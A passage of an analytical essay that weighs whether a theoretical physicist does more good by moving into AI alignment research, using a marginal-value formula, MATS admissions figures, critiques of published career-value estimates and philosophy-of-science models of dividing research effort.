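Wentworth thought the supply of recruits made this worse. Many were ordinary science undergraduates from effective altruist student groups who could not see where to start on the hardest problems, whereas physicists, in his experience, could almost at once. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He did not insist on a doctorate, since his own highest qualification is an undergraduate degree.

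In the formula's terms, he was claiming that *q* on these problems is near zero for most recruits and well above zero for a good physicist. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because an outsider to an established field competes with people who have mastered its methods, while these problems have no methods to master yet. His claim gives a physicist little reason to expect a high *q* in ordinary experiments on existing models, which already have established methods.

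One reader replied that the idea had more or less been tried and had not worked. He cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent time at OpenAI and, he thought, mostly applied techniques he already knew. The reader had also recruited in France, choosing medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the country's most selective science school. Those who later did well in the field were the ones who cared about the problem, had already read about it and were willing to publish their work online, rather than the most brilliant. He predicted that few physicists would be interested, and that those few would not do good work.

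This is weak evidence against Wentworth. Aaronson is one person and not a physicist. The French students were young, as the reader admitted, while Wentworth's argument was about people with years of advanced training. Someone else in the same discussion pointed out that their organisations had never tried to recruit doctoral students. But Wentworth's evidence is no better, because the physicists who impressed him had chosen to attend a conference on alignment theory. The French experience is more useful as a warning about motivation, since people who can produce papers in physics may not do as well in a new field if they find its questions dull.

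Some physicists have succeeded in AI safety. Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, took a doctorate in physics in 2023. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, he named Jesse Hoogland and Paul Riechers as people who went through MATS and started new lines of research. Both trained in theoretical physics and later co-founded research organisations, Timaeus and Simplex respectively. Kidd said that most people who start new directions in AI safety had first spent years in scientific doctorates, which is close to Wentworth's view. But nobody has published a count of the physicists who tried to move and gave up, so we can't infer from these successes what *q* a typical physicist should expect.

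### Who would otherwise have done the work

*c* depends on what limits the field. University physics has a nearly fixed number of posts. If a newcomer would write ten papers in a post and the next candidate would write nine, and the next candidate then leaves physics, the field gains one paper and *c* is 0.1. More often the next candidate takes a post at a less famous university, displacing somebody else, and so on until the last person in the chain leaves the profession. If that person would have written four papers, the field gains six and *c* is 0.6. The longer estimate for the Soviet mathematicians, a net gain of about two papers in three, fits the second pattern better.

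Replacement also happens in the field a researcher leaves. A theorist who gives up a permanent post opens it to somebody who would otherwise have left physics, so physics loses only the difference between their contributions. Anyone who uses a low *c* for a field they might join should do the same for the field they would leave.

In a field that can't fill its posts, by contrast, *c* is 1 if the post would have stayed empty for the whole time, but employers usually find somebody in the end. Suppose that a researcher stays for four years. Without them, the employer would have searched for a year and then hired someone 90 per cent as productive for the other three. The replacement would have done 2.7 years' worth of the work, so the researcher adds 1.3 years' worth out of four, and *c* is about a third. Most of that comes from the year of delay.

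Kidd reported that some alignment employers say they have the money and the need to hire but find too few people who meet their standard. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. A strong candidate who hears this should ask how long similar jobs have stayed open.

Beginners are usually held back by a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described many talented junior people entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers choose people who need little help, and often rely on a recommendation from somebody they trust. Kidd mentioned one manager at Anthropic with 18 people reporting to them.

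Suppose a beginner with a *q* of 0.5 takes up a tenth of the time of a supervisor with a *q* of 3. The beginner produces 0.5 units and the supervisor produces 0.3 fewer, so the net gain is 0.2. If the supervisor would otherwise have taken on another beginner with a *q* of 0.45, the gain is 0.05, and *c* is 0.1. Now suppose an experienced researcher with a *q* of 1.5 arrives and spends three-tenths of their time supervising three beginners with a *q* of 0.5 who would otherwise have had no place. The field gains 1.05 units from the researcher's own work and 1.5 from the beginners. Counting only the researcher's own work would understate their value by more than half.

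A shortage of money has much the same effect as a shortage of supervisors, and a field can be short of money at one stage and of supervisors at another. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors who asked for 223 trainees in total, but it expected to accept only 80. It had more mentoring on offer than places for trainees, though people who completed the programme then met employers who were short of supervisors.

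### Applicants and places at MATS

The field has become hard to enter, judging by the programme's own figures. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants and considered roughly 600 of them for places with particular mentors. It made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put 63 people on a waiting list. Kidd said in January that applications were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year and the field by about 25 per cent. If applications grow by 50 per cent a year and the field by 25 per cent, the number of applicants for each post doubles in just under four years, and *c* falls for an applicant of ordinary strength.

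Most people admitted to MATS stay in AI safety. Kidd said that 80 per cent of its 446 former trainees had gone on to permanent work in the field, some as independent researchers living on grants. MATS now puts the figure at 75 per cent for everyone who finished before 2026. These rates show that the programme chooses people who can find work, but not what would have happened if it had chosen others. Comparing the last people admitted with the 63 on the waiting list would be a better test.

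In a survey of former trainees from 2025, reported by MATS, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills increase the amount of work done in the field. A stronger CV or a reference helps someone get a job, but the field gains only if it helps the employer make a better choice or if the employer would otherwise have hired nobody. Respondents volunteered for the survey, and successful trainees were probably more willing to answer.

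### Small differences in rank

When a programme has 120 places, the 121st candidate gets in if any of the first 120 withdraws. *c* therefore depends on the gap between a person's output and that of the first candidate not admitted. The size of that gap depends on how output varies with rank. The table compares two imaginary sets of candidates. In one, output is inversely proportional to rank, so the second candidate produces half as much as the first and the tenth a tenth as much. In the other, output falls evenly from 100 for the first candidate to 80 for the 121st.

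| Rank | Output, steep decline | *c*, steep decline | Output, gentle decline | *c*, gentle decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 98.5 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | less than 0.01 |

One step down in rank can thus halve a researcher's contribution at the top of a steep list but barely change it near the bottom. The last person admitted adds very little in either version. The very wide spread of productivity among American professors, described earlier, supports the steep version, as does MATS's guess that the best one to five trainees of summer 2023 may account for most of that group's impact. In the steep column, the top five produce 43 per cent of the total.

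Selectors mostly can't rank people correctly, although all this assumes that they can. In three groups of 55 to 67 trainees, MATS found that applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave. A standard coding test predicted who would get in but not who would do well. MATS concluded that selectors can probably identify the weakest applicants, but that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

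Medical schools have had similar trouble. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied 4,659 graduates of programmes that combine a medical degree with a research doctorate. None of the measures they tried, including grades and test scores, predicted performance on the course or how much research graduates did afterwards, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Both studies cover only people who had already been selected and who differ less than applicants do, so the measures may work better on a whole pool of applicants.

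If selectors are partly guessing, people on the waiting list may be nearly as good on average as those with offers, even when individual output varies a hundredfold. An applicant who knows only that they got in should therefore assume a low *c*. Only evidence the selectors lacked or ignored would justify a higher figure, such as a result that other researchers in the field have already used.

### What employers would pay to keep someone

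In a 2018 survey, effective altruism organisations said how much money would make up for losing a recent recruit for three years. *Quant model for AI safety donations* quotes average answers of $450,000 for a junior recruit and $3 million for a senior one. These sums seem to suggest that one more applicant would be extremely valuable.

There are good reasons to discount employers' estimates of what their recent hires are worth. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, 80,000 Hours thought it quite likely that the employers were mistaken, since they might take the money if they really had to choose. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* adds that an organisation with no good use for extra donations will name a large sum even if the recruit contributes little. It also explains that such employers don't hire faster because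 recruiting takes staff time and people who would do the job well may be unable to prove it beforehand. Employers were also asked about losing someone they already knew and had trained, whereas *c* depends on the difference between that person and the next candidate.

In a 2024 survey, leaders in the same movement compared their first and second choices for a post, which comes closer to measuring *c*. Their answers implied that the first choice was on average about 23 per cent more valuable for a junior post and 46 per cent more valuable for a senior one. The second choice would then do 81 per cent as much good in a junior post and 68 per cent as much in a senior one, which gives a *c* of 0.19 and 0.32 respectively. For junior posts, individual estimates of the gap ranged from 5 or 10 per cent to about 100 per cent, which would put *c* between 0.05 and 0.5.

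These figures may still be too high. Employers had seen their first choice at work but could only imagine the second, and respondents had half an hour for the whole questionnaire. One reader noted that the senior figure, taken literally, means an employer would accept the first choice working about two-thirds time in place of the second choice working full-time. That seems plausible for a research director but not for most posts. On the other hand, the figures leave out the time an employer would spend searching again, which raises *c*.

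### Estimating *q* and *c*

A person considering a move can get usable figures in a few weeks.

1. Begin with *q* in the present field, judged by work that others have used. Multiply it by about 0.85 for a move to an adjacent area, or by 0.3 to 0.6 for a distant one. Raise it year by year as experience builds up, and average it over the years of work that seem likely.
2. Do a small piece of real research in the new field. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks his MATS applicants to spend ten hours finding something interesting about the inside of a model, with AI tools allowed. Anybody can set themselves such a task and ask a researcher in the field to judge the result.
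3. If that goes well, try something longer. Some employers told MATS that they would like four-week work trials. They also found that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.
4. Ask employers whom they would hire otherwise, how good that person is and how long the search would take. Then work out *c* as in the examples above, and do the same for the post the person would be leaving or turning down.
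5. Repeat the comparison with the highest and lowest figures that seem reasonable. If the same field wins each time, more precision is unnecessary.

Someone who knows too little about alignment to choose a trial project could take a course first. BlueDot's courses came first among the recommended ways to prepare in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which drew on 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. A mentor in the new field is also worth finding early. Xiang and colleagues estimated that having a referee who published in the target subject removed about three-quarters of the penalty in doctoral admissions, though the result was statistically significant on only two of their three measures of distance.

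A ten-hour trial project can be worth far more than the time it takes. Suppose a physicist sees a one-in-four chance that their *q* in alignment is 2 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.2, and that moving is worthwhile only if it is above 0.8. The expected value is 0.65, so without a trial the physicist should stay, which is worth the equivalent of 0.8. If a trial revealed the true figure, they would move only if it was 2, and the average would rise to 1.1. That is an improvement of more than a third, for half a per cent of a working year. No ten-hour project is that reliable, and a bad first attempt may reflect an unfamiliar tool more than a lack of ability. A second attempt on a different problem, a month later, would help to show which.

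## A worked comparison of AI alignment and theoretical physics

Two students choosing their own careers have each published an estimate of the value of one more AI safety researcher. Both estimates contain errors that someone comparing alignment with physics could easily repeat, although neither includes the value of the work the student would have done instead.

### Average value mistaken for marginal value

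In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student who wrote algorithms for simulating quantum systems, hoped to move into AI safety. Taylor made a table of how much such a career would be worth under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor concluded that it would look unimportant only to someone confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway.

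Taylor estimated one researcher's contribution by dividing the chance that the whole research community would avert a disaster, such as 10 per cent, by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average value per researcher. A field of 500 people should have well over half the chance of averting the disaster that a field of 1,000 has, so the second 500 must add less than the first.

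Taylor accepted this and added a correction, which assumes that each newcomer adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. The user sets that percentage by judging how much of its effect the field would keep at half its size. If 1,000 researchers have a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster, the correction works out as follows:

| Effect kept at half the size | Extra chance from one more researcher | Relative to the average |
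|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 in 15,000 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 1 in 36,000 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1 in 182,000 | 0.05 |

The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the risk, and expected the result to be slightly smaller than Taylor's. If a doubling removes 5 per cent of the risk, adding one unit of effort to 1,000 removes 1/14,000 of it. Dividing by headcount is therefore nearly accurate for some curves but wrong by a factor of 18 for others.

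Taylor also argued that people who don't yet know how good they will be should treat themselves as a random draw from the field, and so expect to make an average contribution. That is a sound way to choose *q*, but it doesn't remove the error, because even a person of average ability adds less than the average value.

Another commenter thought the point was a little nitpicky, since nobody can write down the true curve. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone while an organisation full of them might succeed, and a logarithmic curve would not show that. This is a fair objection to forecasting what a much larger field would achieve, but it matters less for one person joining a field that already has a thousand researchers.

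### A career priced in donations

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used doublings from the start. Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania whose alternative was to start a company and donate the profits, so the estimate is in dollars donated to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considers most cost-effective.

The student graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until AI either solves the problem or kills everyone. A beginner counts as 0.3 of an average researcher for two years and 0.7 after that, which comes to 1.7 research-years. The rest is multiplication:

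| Input | Running result |
|---|---|
| 1.7 research-years added to about 15,000 | 0.00016 doublings |
| Each doubling removes 5% of the risk | 1 part in 122,000 of the risk |
| The risk of catastrophe is 0.75% | 1 in 16 million |
| 30% of the work would not have happened otherwise | 1 in 54 million |
| 90 billion people are at stake | about 1,650 lives |
| Donors can save a life for $4,000 | $6.6 million |

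The 15,000 research-years are three times the 5,000 counted for 2026, and the field would reach 15,000 in 2032 if it kept growing by 21 per cent a year. Most of the 90 billion people are not yet alive. With 3.3 billion births in each generation and a 2 per cent chance per generation of extinction from other causes, the expected number of future births is 165 billion. Halving that, because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe, and adding the people alive now gives about 90 billion. The 5 per cent comes from a comment on Taylor's table, and Hazem says that nobody has measured it.

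The post's total is $13.6 million, about twice what its inputs give. It also uses a cost of $5,400 per life, to allow for donations that AI would make pointless, and at that cost the inputs give $8.9 million. The post doesn't explain the difference. Its calculator may have omitted a factor of one-half, such as the chance of recovery. One of its sensitivity tests is also wrong. The result is proportional to the share of risk that a doubling removes, so lowering that share from 5 to 3 per cent should reduce the equivalent donation from $5.1 million a year to $3.1 million, not to the $1 million the post reports.

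The risk figure was a much larger mistake. Hazem had credited the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, and in May 2026 one of its members pointed out that the group's real figure was 25 per cent. Samotsvety (2022) had asked 11 forecasters for the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and their answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent. The lowest answer was four times the figure in the post. Hazem couldn't say where 0.75 had come from, and had probably not checked it while using an AI model to find sources.

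Using 25 per cent raises the result 33-fold, from $6.6 million to about $220 million. This correction is probably too large, because some people might survive a takeover and because the five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety gave 14 per cent. The member who found the error thought most of the other inputs were reasonable. Hazem left the text unchanged, under a notice warning that other numbers were likely to be wrong, and now endorses it only as showing what sceptical assumptions imply.

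But other assumptions can be more sceptical still. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. With everything else in the table above unchanged, the value of the career is:

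| Chance of catastrophe | Whose figure | 90 billion people | Only the 8 billion alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptical group | $1.1 million | $0.09 million |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the earlier tournament | $3.4 million | $0.3 million |
| 0.75% | The post's mistaken figure | $6.6 million | $0.6 million |
| 3% | Specialists in the same tournament | $26 million | $2.4 million |
| 20% | Worried group | $177 million | $16 million |
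| 25% | Samotsvety | $221 million | $20 million |

In the top right-hand corner, 3.6 years of safety research are worth $94,000 in donations, or $26,000 a year, an amount many graduates could donate. The post concludes that even a sceptic should put the value in the millions, but this holds only for sceptics who give weight to future people.

### The comparison with physics

A physicist who is thinking of moving needs the same estimate for both fields, made in the same way. The table uses the formula from the beginning, *s* × *V* × *q* × *c*, but leaves out *V*, the value of a doubling:

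| Input | Alignment | Theoretical physics | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-years to date | 5,000 | 500,000 | Sourced for alignment; an illustrative round figure for physics |
| *s*, in millionths of a doubling | 288 | 2.88 | Calculated as 1.44 ÷ research-years |
| *q*, relative productivity | 0.5 | 1 | Illustrative |
| *c*, work nobody else would have done | 0.5 | 0.2 | Illustrative |
| *s* × *q* × *c*, in millionths of a doubling | 72 | 0.58 | Calculated |

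The alignment figure is based on the headcount in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Multiplying each organisation's staff by the years it has existed gives about 3,500 research-years to the end of 2025, with roughly 1,000 more in 2026. The physics figure lies between the earlier estimates for high-energy theory (230,000) and for all theoretical physics (700,000). A *q* of 0.5 is within the range suggested earlier for the first years after a long move. The two values of *c* are for an experienced person who joins a field short of supervisors and gives up a university post that somebody nearly as good would fill.

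Dividing 72 by 0.58 gives the break-even ratio, which is easier to follow as a product:

break-even ratio = 100 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 125

The ratio starts at 100 because one research-year adds 100 times as much to alignment as to physics, relative to the work already done in each field. Moving halves the physicist's productivity, which reduces the ratio to 50. The ratio then rises to 125, because other physicists would make up four-fifths of the work lost to physics, while half of the newcomer's work in alignment would not otherwise have been done. Moving therefore does more good unless doubling the work done in physics is worth at least 125 times as much as doubling it in alignment.

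Whether physics could be worth that much depends on *V*, which is useful to estimate even very roughly. For alignment, if we use the sceptical group's risk of 0.12 per cent, assume that a catastrophe kills everyone, and keep the guess that a doubling removes 5 per cent of the risk, a doubling saves an expected 480,000 of the people alive now.

In the earlier physics illustration, a billion people would each pay €2 a year to have a deeper theory of matter. Another 500,000 research-years of work would take 20,000 theorists 25 years. If all that work appeared at once and was enough to produce the theory, people would have it up to 25 years sooner, which would be worth up to €50 billion. At about €100,000 for a year of healthy life, €50 billion equals about 12,500 lives with 40 years left.

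On these figures, a doubling in physics is worth about a fortieth of a doubling in alignment. Someone who thinks that understanding nature is worth a thousand times what people would pay for it would put the ratio of physics to alignment at 26. That is still below the break-even ratio of 125, but it would not be below break-even under some other reasonable assumptions.

### Changing the assumptions

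Three changes, each of them unfavourable to alignment, are enough to remove its advantage:

| Change | Break-even ratio, this change alone | With the changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 125 |
| Alignment has 50,000 research-years behind it | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The physicist's *q* in alignment is 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| A 30% chance that the work does equal harm | 50 | 1 |

The earlier count that included outside researchers came to 9,000 research-years, which would give a ratio of 69. A count can reach 50,000 only by including a lot of ordinary research on making AI systems reliable, and counting physics by the same rule would raise the ratio again.

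A *q* of 0.1 is well below the 0.3 that the pivot penalty suggests for the longest moves, but that penalty was estimated only from people who published. A physicist who spends two years learning AI alignment, produces little and goes back to physics might well average 0.1.

Allowing for harm addresses the main criticism of Hazem's estimate. Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, and called this the estimate's biggest omission. Yudkowsky replied that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive. Another commenter mentioned a calculator by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Under its default settings, a small alignment project usually has no effect, but if it has one, the chance that it does good is 70 per cent. If the other 30 per cent is a chance of equally large harm, the expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3, or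 0.4 of what it would be if any effect were certain to be good. If good and harm were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero, however neglected the field is.

With all three changes the ratio is 1, so physics is the better choice for anyone who thinks a doubling in physics is worth more than one in alignment. The rough values above, which make a doubling in physics worth a fortieth of one in alignment, would still favour moving to alignment. Valuing understanding a thousand times more highly would favour staying in physics by a factor of 26.

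Other changes to the starting case have smaller effects, with one exception:

| Change to the starting case | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| Only string theory and quantum gravity (70,000 research-years) | 17.5 |
| *c* in physics is two-thirds, as for the Soviet mathematicians | 37.5 |
| Theorists spend half their time teaching | 62.5 |
| Progress in alignment follows the square root of effort | 105 |
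| All theoretical physics (700,000 research-years) | 175 |
| *q* in alignment averages 0.96 over ten years | 240 |

The first row is the exception, and it is the right comparison for a string theorist. With the broader count of 9,000 research-years for alignment, the ratio falls further, to about 10. The starting figure of 125 is therefore too high for the string theorists in the original argument.

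Using a square-root curve changes the result only slightly here, although the choice of returns curve made a tenfold difference earlier. The earlier comparison assumed that the two fields would be equally valuable at equal size. In this one, *V* is the value of the next doubling, and one more research-year supplies about 1.2/*E* of that doubling on a square-root curve and 1.44/*E* on a logarithmic one. The curve still matters when estimating *V* from what past doublings achieved.

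So the answer depends mostly on *V*, the chance of harm and how the analyst draws the boundaries of the fields. *V* differs by a factor of about 200 depending on whether the analyst uses the sceptical group's forecast of the risk or Samotsvety's, and it also depends on a guess about the share of the risk that a doubling removes. A twofold error in either headcount, or the difference between a *q* of 0.4 and one of 0.6, hardly matters by comparison. The price of saving a life cancels out because it is a unit common to both fields.

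### Work that extra people cannot hasten

All these ratios assume that adding one researcher brings results forward. In Soares's model of alignment, which has four pieces of 25 years each, another researcher may not do so. If four-fifths of the value of a doubling depends on such serial work, and the new researcher can help only with the rest, the starting ratio falls from 125 to 25. If the same is true of physics, the ratio stays at 125. The comparison therefore also depends on whether alignment is more serial than physics, and by how much.

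*The impact you might have working on AI safety* treats a person's contribution as a speed-up in alignment work, which needs to be finished before dangerous AI arrives. For simplicity, it assumes the size of the speed-up is certain. In a field of 1,000 people whose efforts add up, one year of one person's research saves about nine hours. In serial work, most people save no time, but one in a thousand might find a shortcut that saves a year. The average saving is again about nine hours, and the two cases are worth nearly the same if the deadline is about equally likely to fall at any point in that year.

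The equivalence fails for bigger and rarer successes, which is why the model comes with a warning that using an expected speed-up can go completely wrong in extreme cases. A one-in-20,000 chance of saving 20 years also gives an average speed-up of nine hours. But if the method was only ten years away, nobody can bring it forward by more than ten years, so the chance is worth half as much as it appears.

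A physicist who wants to do serial work should therefore replace *s* with a direct estimate of the chance of finding the right concepts and of how many other people are already trying the same approach. A field's tiny size gives no advantage to someone who would only wait for its leading thinkers to finish.

### A student with no field yet

A student who has not specialised loses nothing by moving, so *q* can be the same in both fields. Beginners are easy to replace in both, so a *c* of 0.2 is reasonable for each. If the student could start research tomorrow, the ratio would be 100 × 1 × 1, or 100.

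But a third-year undergraduate may need eight years to finish a doctorate. By then, alignment would have accumulated about 23,000 research-years if it grew at 21 per cent a year, and physics, adding 20,000 a year, would have 660,000, so the ratio would fall to 29. For a student who could start in four years, after a first degree and some training, the ratio would be 54. Applications to alignment programmes have also been growing faster than the field, and if that halves *c* in alignment, the ratio after eight years would be about 14.

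The student's ratio is lower than the established physicist's, even though the physicist loses half their productivity by moving. Most of the difference comes from the delay. The delay also gives a student with a strong talent for physics more reason to stay in the field than the starting case suggests. For someone who would be three times as productive in physics as in alignment, the ratio is about 10 after eight years, or 5 if *c* has also halved.

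If AI is equally likely to have taken over research in both fields eight years from now, that risk doesn't change the ratio. But if there is only a one-in-three chance that people will still be doing useful research then, both careers lose two-thirds of their expected value, and a third option that produces results sooner may be better for the student than either. The ratio can't show this because it compares only the two fields.

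### A range for the break-even ratio

A single figure for the value of a career can hide large disagreements. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a deliberately low estimate of one life saved per year of work, and a median estimate of one life every five minutes. Safety research does slightly less good than giving £3,000 a year to charity under the low estimate, but a donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match the median one.

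Averaging such estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 0.12 and 25 per cent is 12.6 per cent, about half the higher figure, and the lower figure barely affects it. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to a tenfold error in either direction, is 1.7 per cent. Switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean reduces the estimated value of a career from $111 million to $15 million.

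A break-even ratio avoids part of this problem. Correcting the Samotsvety mistake multiplied the dollar figure by 33, but it would not have changed the ratio of 125, because the size of the risk is part of *V*. The physicist still has to judge *V*, but can see which judgement is needed and how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

The ratio itself is uncertain, and giving each factor a range shows by how much:

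| Factor, alignment relative to physics | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 8 | 140 |
| *q* | 0.1 | 1 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 5 |
| Allowance for harm | 0.4 | 1 |

The range for *s* comes from counts of researchers, and the other ranges are judgements. Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.16 and multiplying all the high ones gives 700, but the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure and the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like ordinary measurement errors, which gives a 90 per cent range for the ratio of roughly 1 to 100, with a middle value of 11.

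A physicist who thinks a doubling in physics is worth less than a doubling in alignment can therefore move with some confidence, and one who thinks it is worth more than a hundred times as much can stay. For someone who considers the two equal but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, moving has about a 90% chance of doing more good. Hazem would act on a comparison between careers only if one looked at least five times better than the other, and the middle value of 11 is above that threshold.

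Some of the uncertainty is easy to remove. A string theorist knows which subject they would be leaving, which narrows the range for *s* to 8–14. If trial projects then ruled out a *q* below 0.3, the range for the ratio would shrink to about 1.4–24. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from *c*, so the next step would be to ask employers in alignment and colleagues in physics who would fill the position if the physicist did not.

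## When many people follow the same advice

The break-even ratio of 125 describes a move by one physicist. If thousands of people act on it, the small field stops being small.

Suppose that everyone who leaves theoretical physics does ten research-years of alignment work. The table starts from the worked comparison's 5,000 research-years in alignment and 500,000 in physics. It assumes logarithmic returns, equally valuable doublings in the two fields and no other growth:

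| People who move | Research-years in alignment | Value of the next one there, relative to physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 5,100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 105,000 | 4.8 |

Ten people hardly change anything, but 10,000 remove 95 per cent of the advantage.

The other factors change too. If half of the world's 20,000 or so theorists left, the field would run out of replacements, and *c* in physics would rise from 0.2 towards 1. If *q* and *c* in alignment stayed the same, the break-even ratio would fall to 4.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.2. Even that figure is too favourable to moving, because 1,000 alignment researchers could not supervise 10,000 newcomers.

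Moving people does good for as long as the next person adds more in the new field than in the old one. Each move narrows the gap, and the moves should stop when the marginal values are equal. Under logarithmic returns a research-year is worth 1.44 × *V* ÷ *E*, so for typical researchers the rule is:

*V*₁ ÷ *E*₁ = *V*₂ ÷ *E*₂

Each field's accumulated research should then be proportional to the value of doubling it. If a doubling in alignment is worth a tenth of one in physics, alignment should grow relative to physics until it reaches 50,000 research-years, a tenth of the physics total. 4,500 people working for ten years would get it there. The people who lose least by moving should go first, and the last should be someone who would do equal good in either field.

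Without coordination, nothing makes people stop at that point. If ten thousand readers each check the same estimate, find it correct for one person and act on it, the combined result could be poor.

### Dividing scientists between two methods

Philosophers of science have studied a smaller version of this problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees the photographs are more promising, so every chemist who wants only the truth uses them. They never find the structure if model-building is the only method that can work.

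Kitcher gave each method a return function, which is its chance of success when *n* people use it. One version is:

chance of success = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance with unlimited labour, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to more people. He assumed for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. That sum is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either method, which is the stopping rule again. With *N* people in all, the number who should use the likelier method is:

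*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

Take 100 chemists, a *p* of 60 per cent for the photographs and 30 per cent for the models, and a *k* of 0.05 for both:

| How the chemists choose | Photographs | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone wants a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Best split | 57 | 43 | 83% |

In the middle row, the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method offers each of them a smaller chance, so some switch to the other. Kitcher argued that vain or greedy scientists can therefore serve the community better than high-minded ones. The chemists still miss the best split because they compare each person's average chance of winning, rather than how much one more person would improve each method's chance of success. At 72 to 28,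 one more person would improve the models' chance 4.5 times as much as the photographs'.

In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to rule out the forces needed to move continents, and most geologists rejected continental drift. Kitcher thought it better for science that a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people use them. A lone chemist gains nothing by switching to such a method, so everyone can stay with the one more likely to succeed. Kitcher noted that a laboratory head can solve this problem by switching a whole team at once. New fields with high fixed costs face the same problem, and a funder who pays for ten posts at once may succeed where ten separate grants over ten years would fail.

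### Credit for being first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this custom, the priority rule, as a way to allocate effort, and argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010), the rule encourages scientists to choose the project most likely to succeed, but also projects with fewer rivals.

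Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. He concluded that the priority rule comes closer to the best split because it sends more people to the project that is likelier to succeed. The example of the chemists shows why some shift is desirable. Suppose that both methods might work, independently of each other, and that a second answer is worthless. Effort on the models is then wasted whenever the photographs succeed, and the best split moves from 57–43 to 63–37. But a prize can shift too many people. If two successful teams are equally likely to be first, chemists who want Kitcher's prize settle at 80–20, although this lowers the chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points.

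A second success can also have value. Romero, another philosopher of science, argues that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. In a field whose results may determine whether a company releases a dangerous system, an independent check could be worth nearly as much as the original finding.

### What scientists know about each other

These models require every scientist to know how many people work on each project and how each project responds to more effort. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested what happens without that knowledge. It placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface, where communication was harder between scientists who were farther apart. Each could join an easy project or an equally valuable one that needed more people.

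The simulation reproduced the earlier results when every scientist could see all the others. When each could see only half as far, most chose the easy project, and when they could see less than about 30 per cent of the full range, nobody worked on the hard one. A scientist who can't see most of the people already on a project overestimates how much one more person will add.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists see what everyone else was working on but disagree about how difficult the projects were. Between 1 and 7 per cent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12 per cent did when Muldoon and Weisberg changed the projects' relative difficulty. With 50 scientists instead of 500, about 17 per cent were misplaced, this time on the hard project. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubted that a research programme has an objective chance of success. A programme based on a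 false assumption was always going to fail, so a 25 per cent chance of success can only be somebody's belief, and scientists' beliefs often differ.

The simulation is artificial, but someone choosing a field is in much the same position. A physicist knows which colleagues are thinking of moving to alignment, but not how many strangers are. Lists of alignment researchers that include only the dedicated organisations also miss many people, since the broader count is about three times as high.

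### From rival methods to different fields

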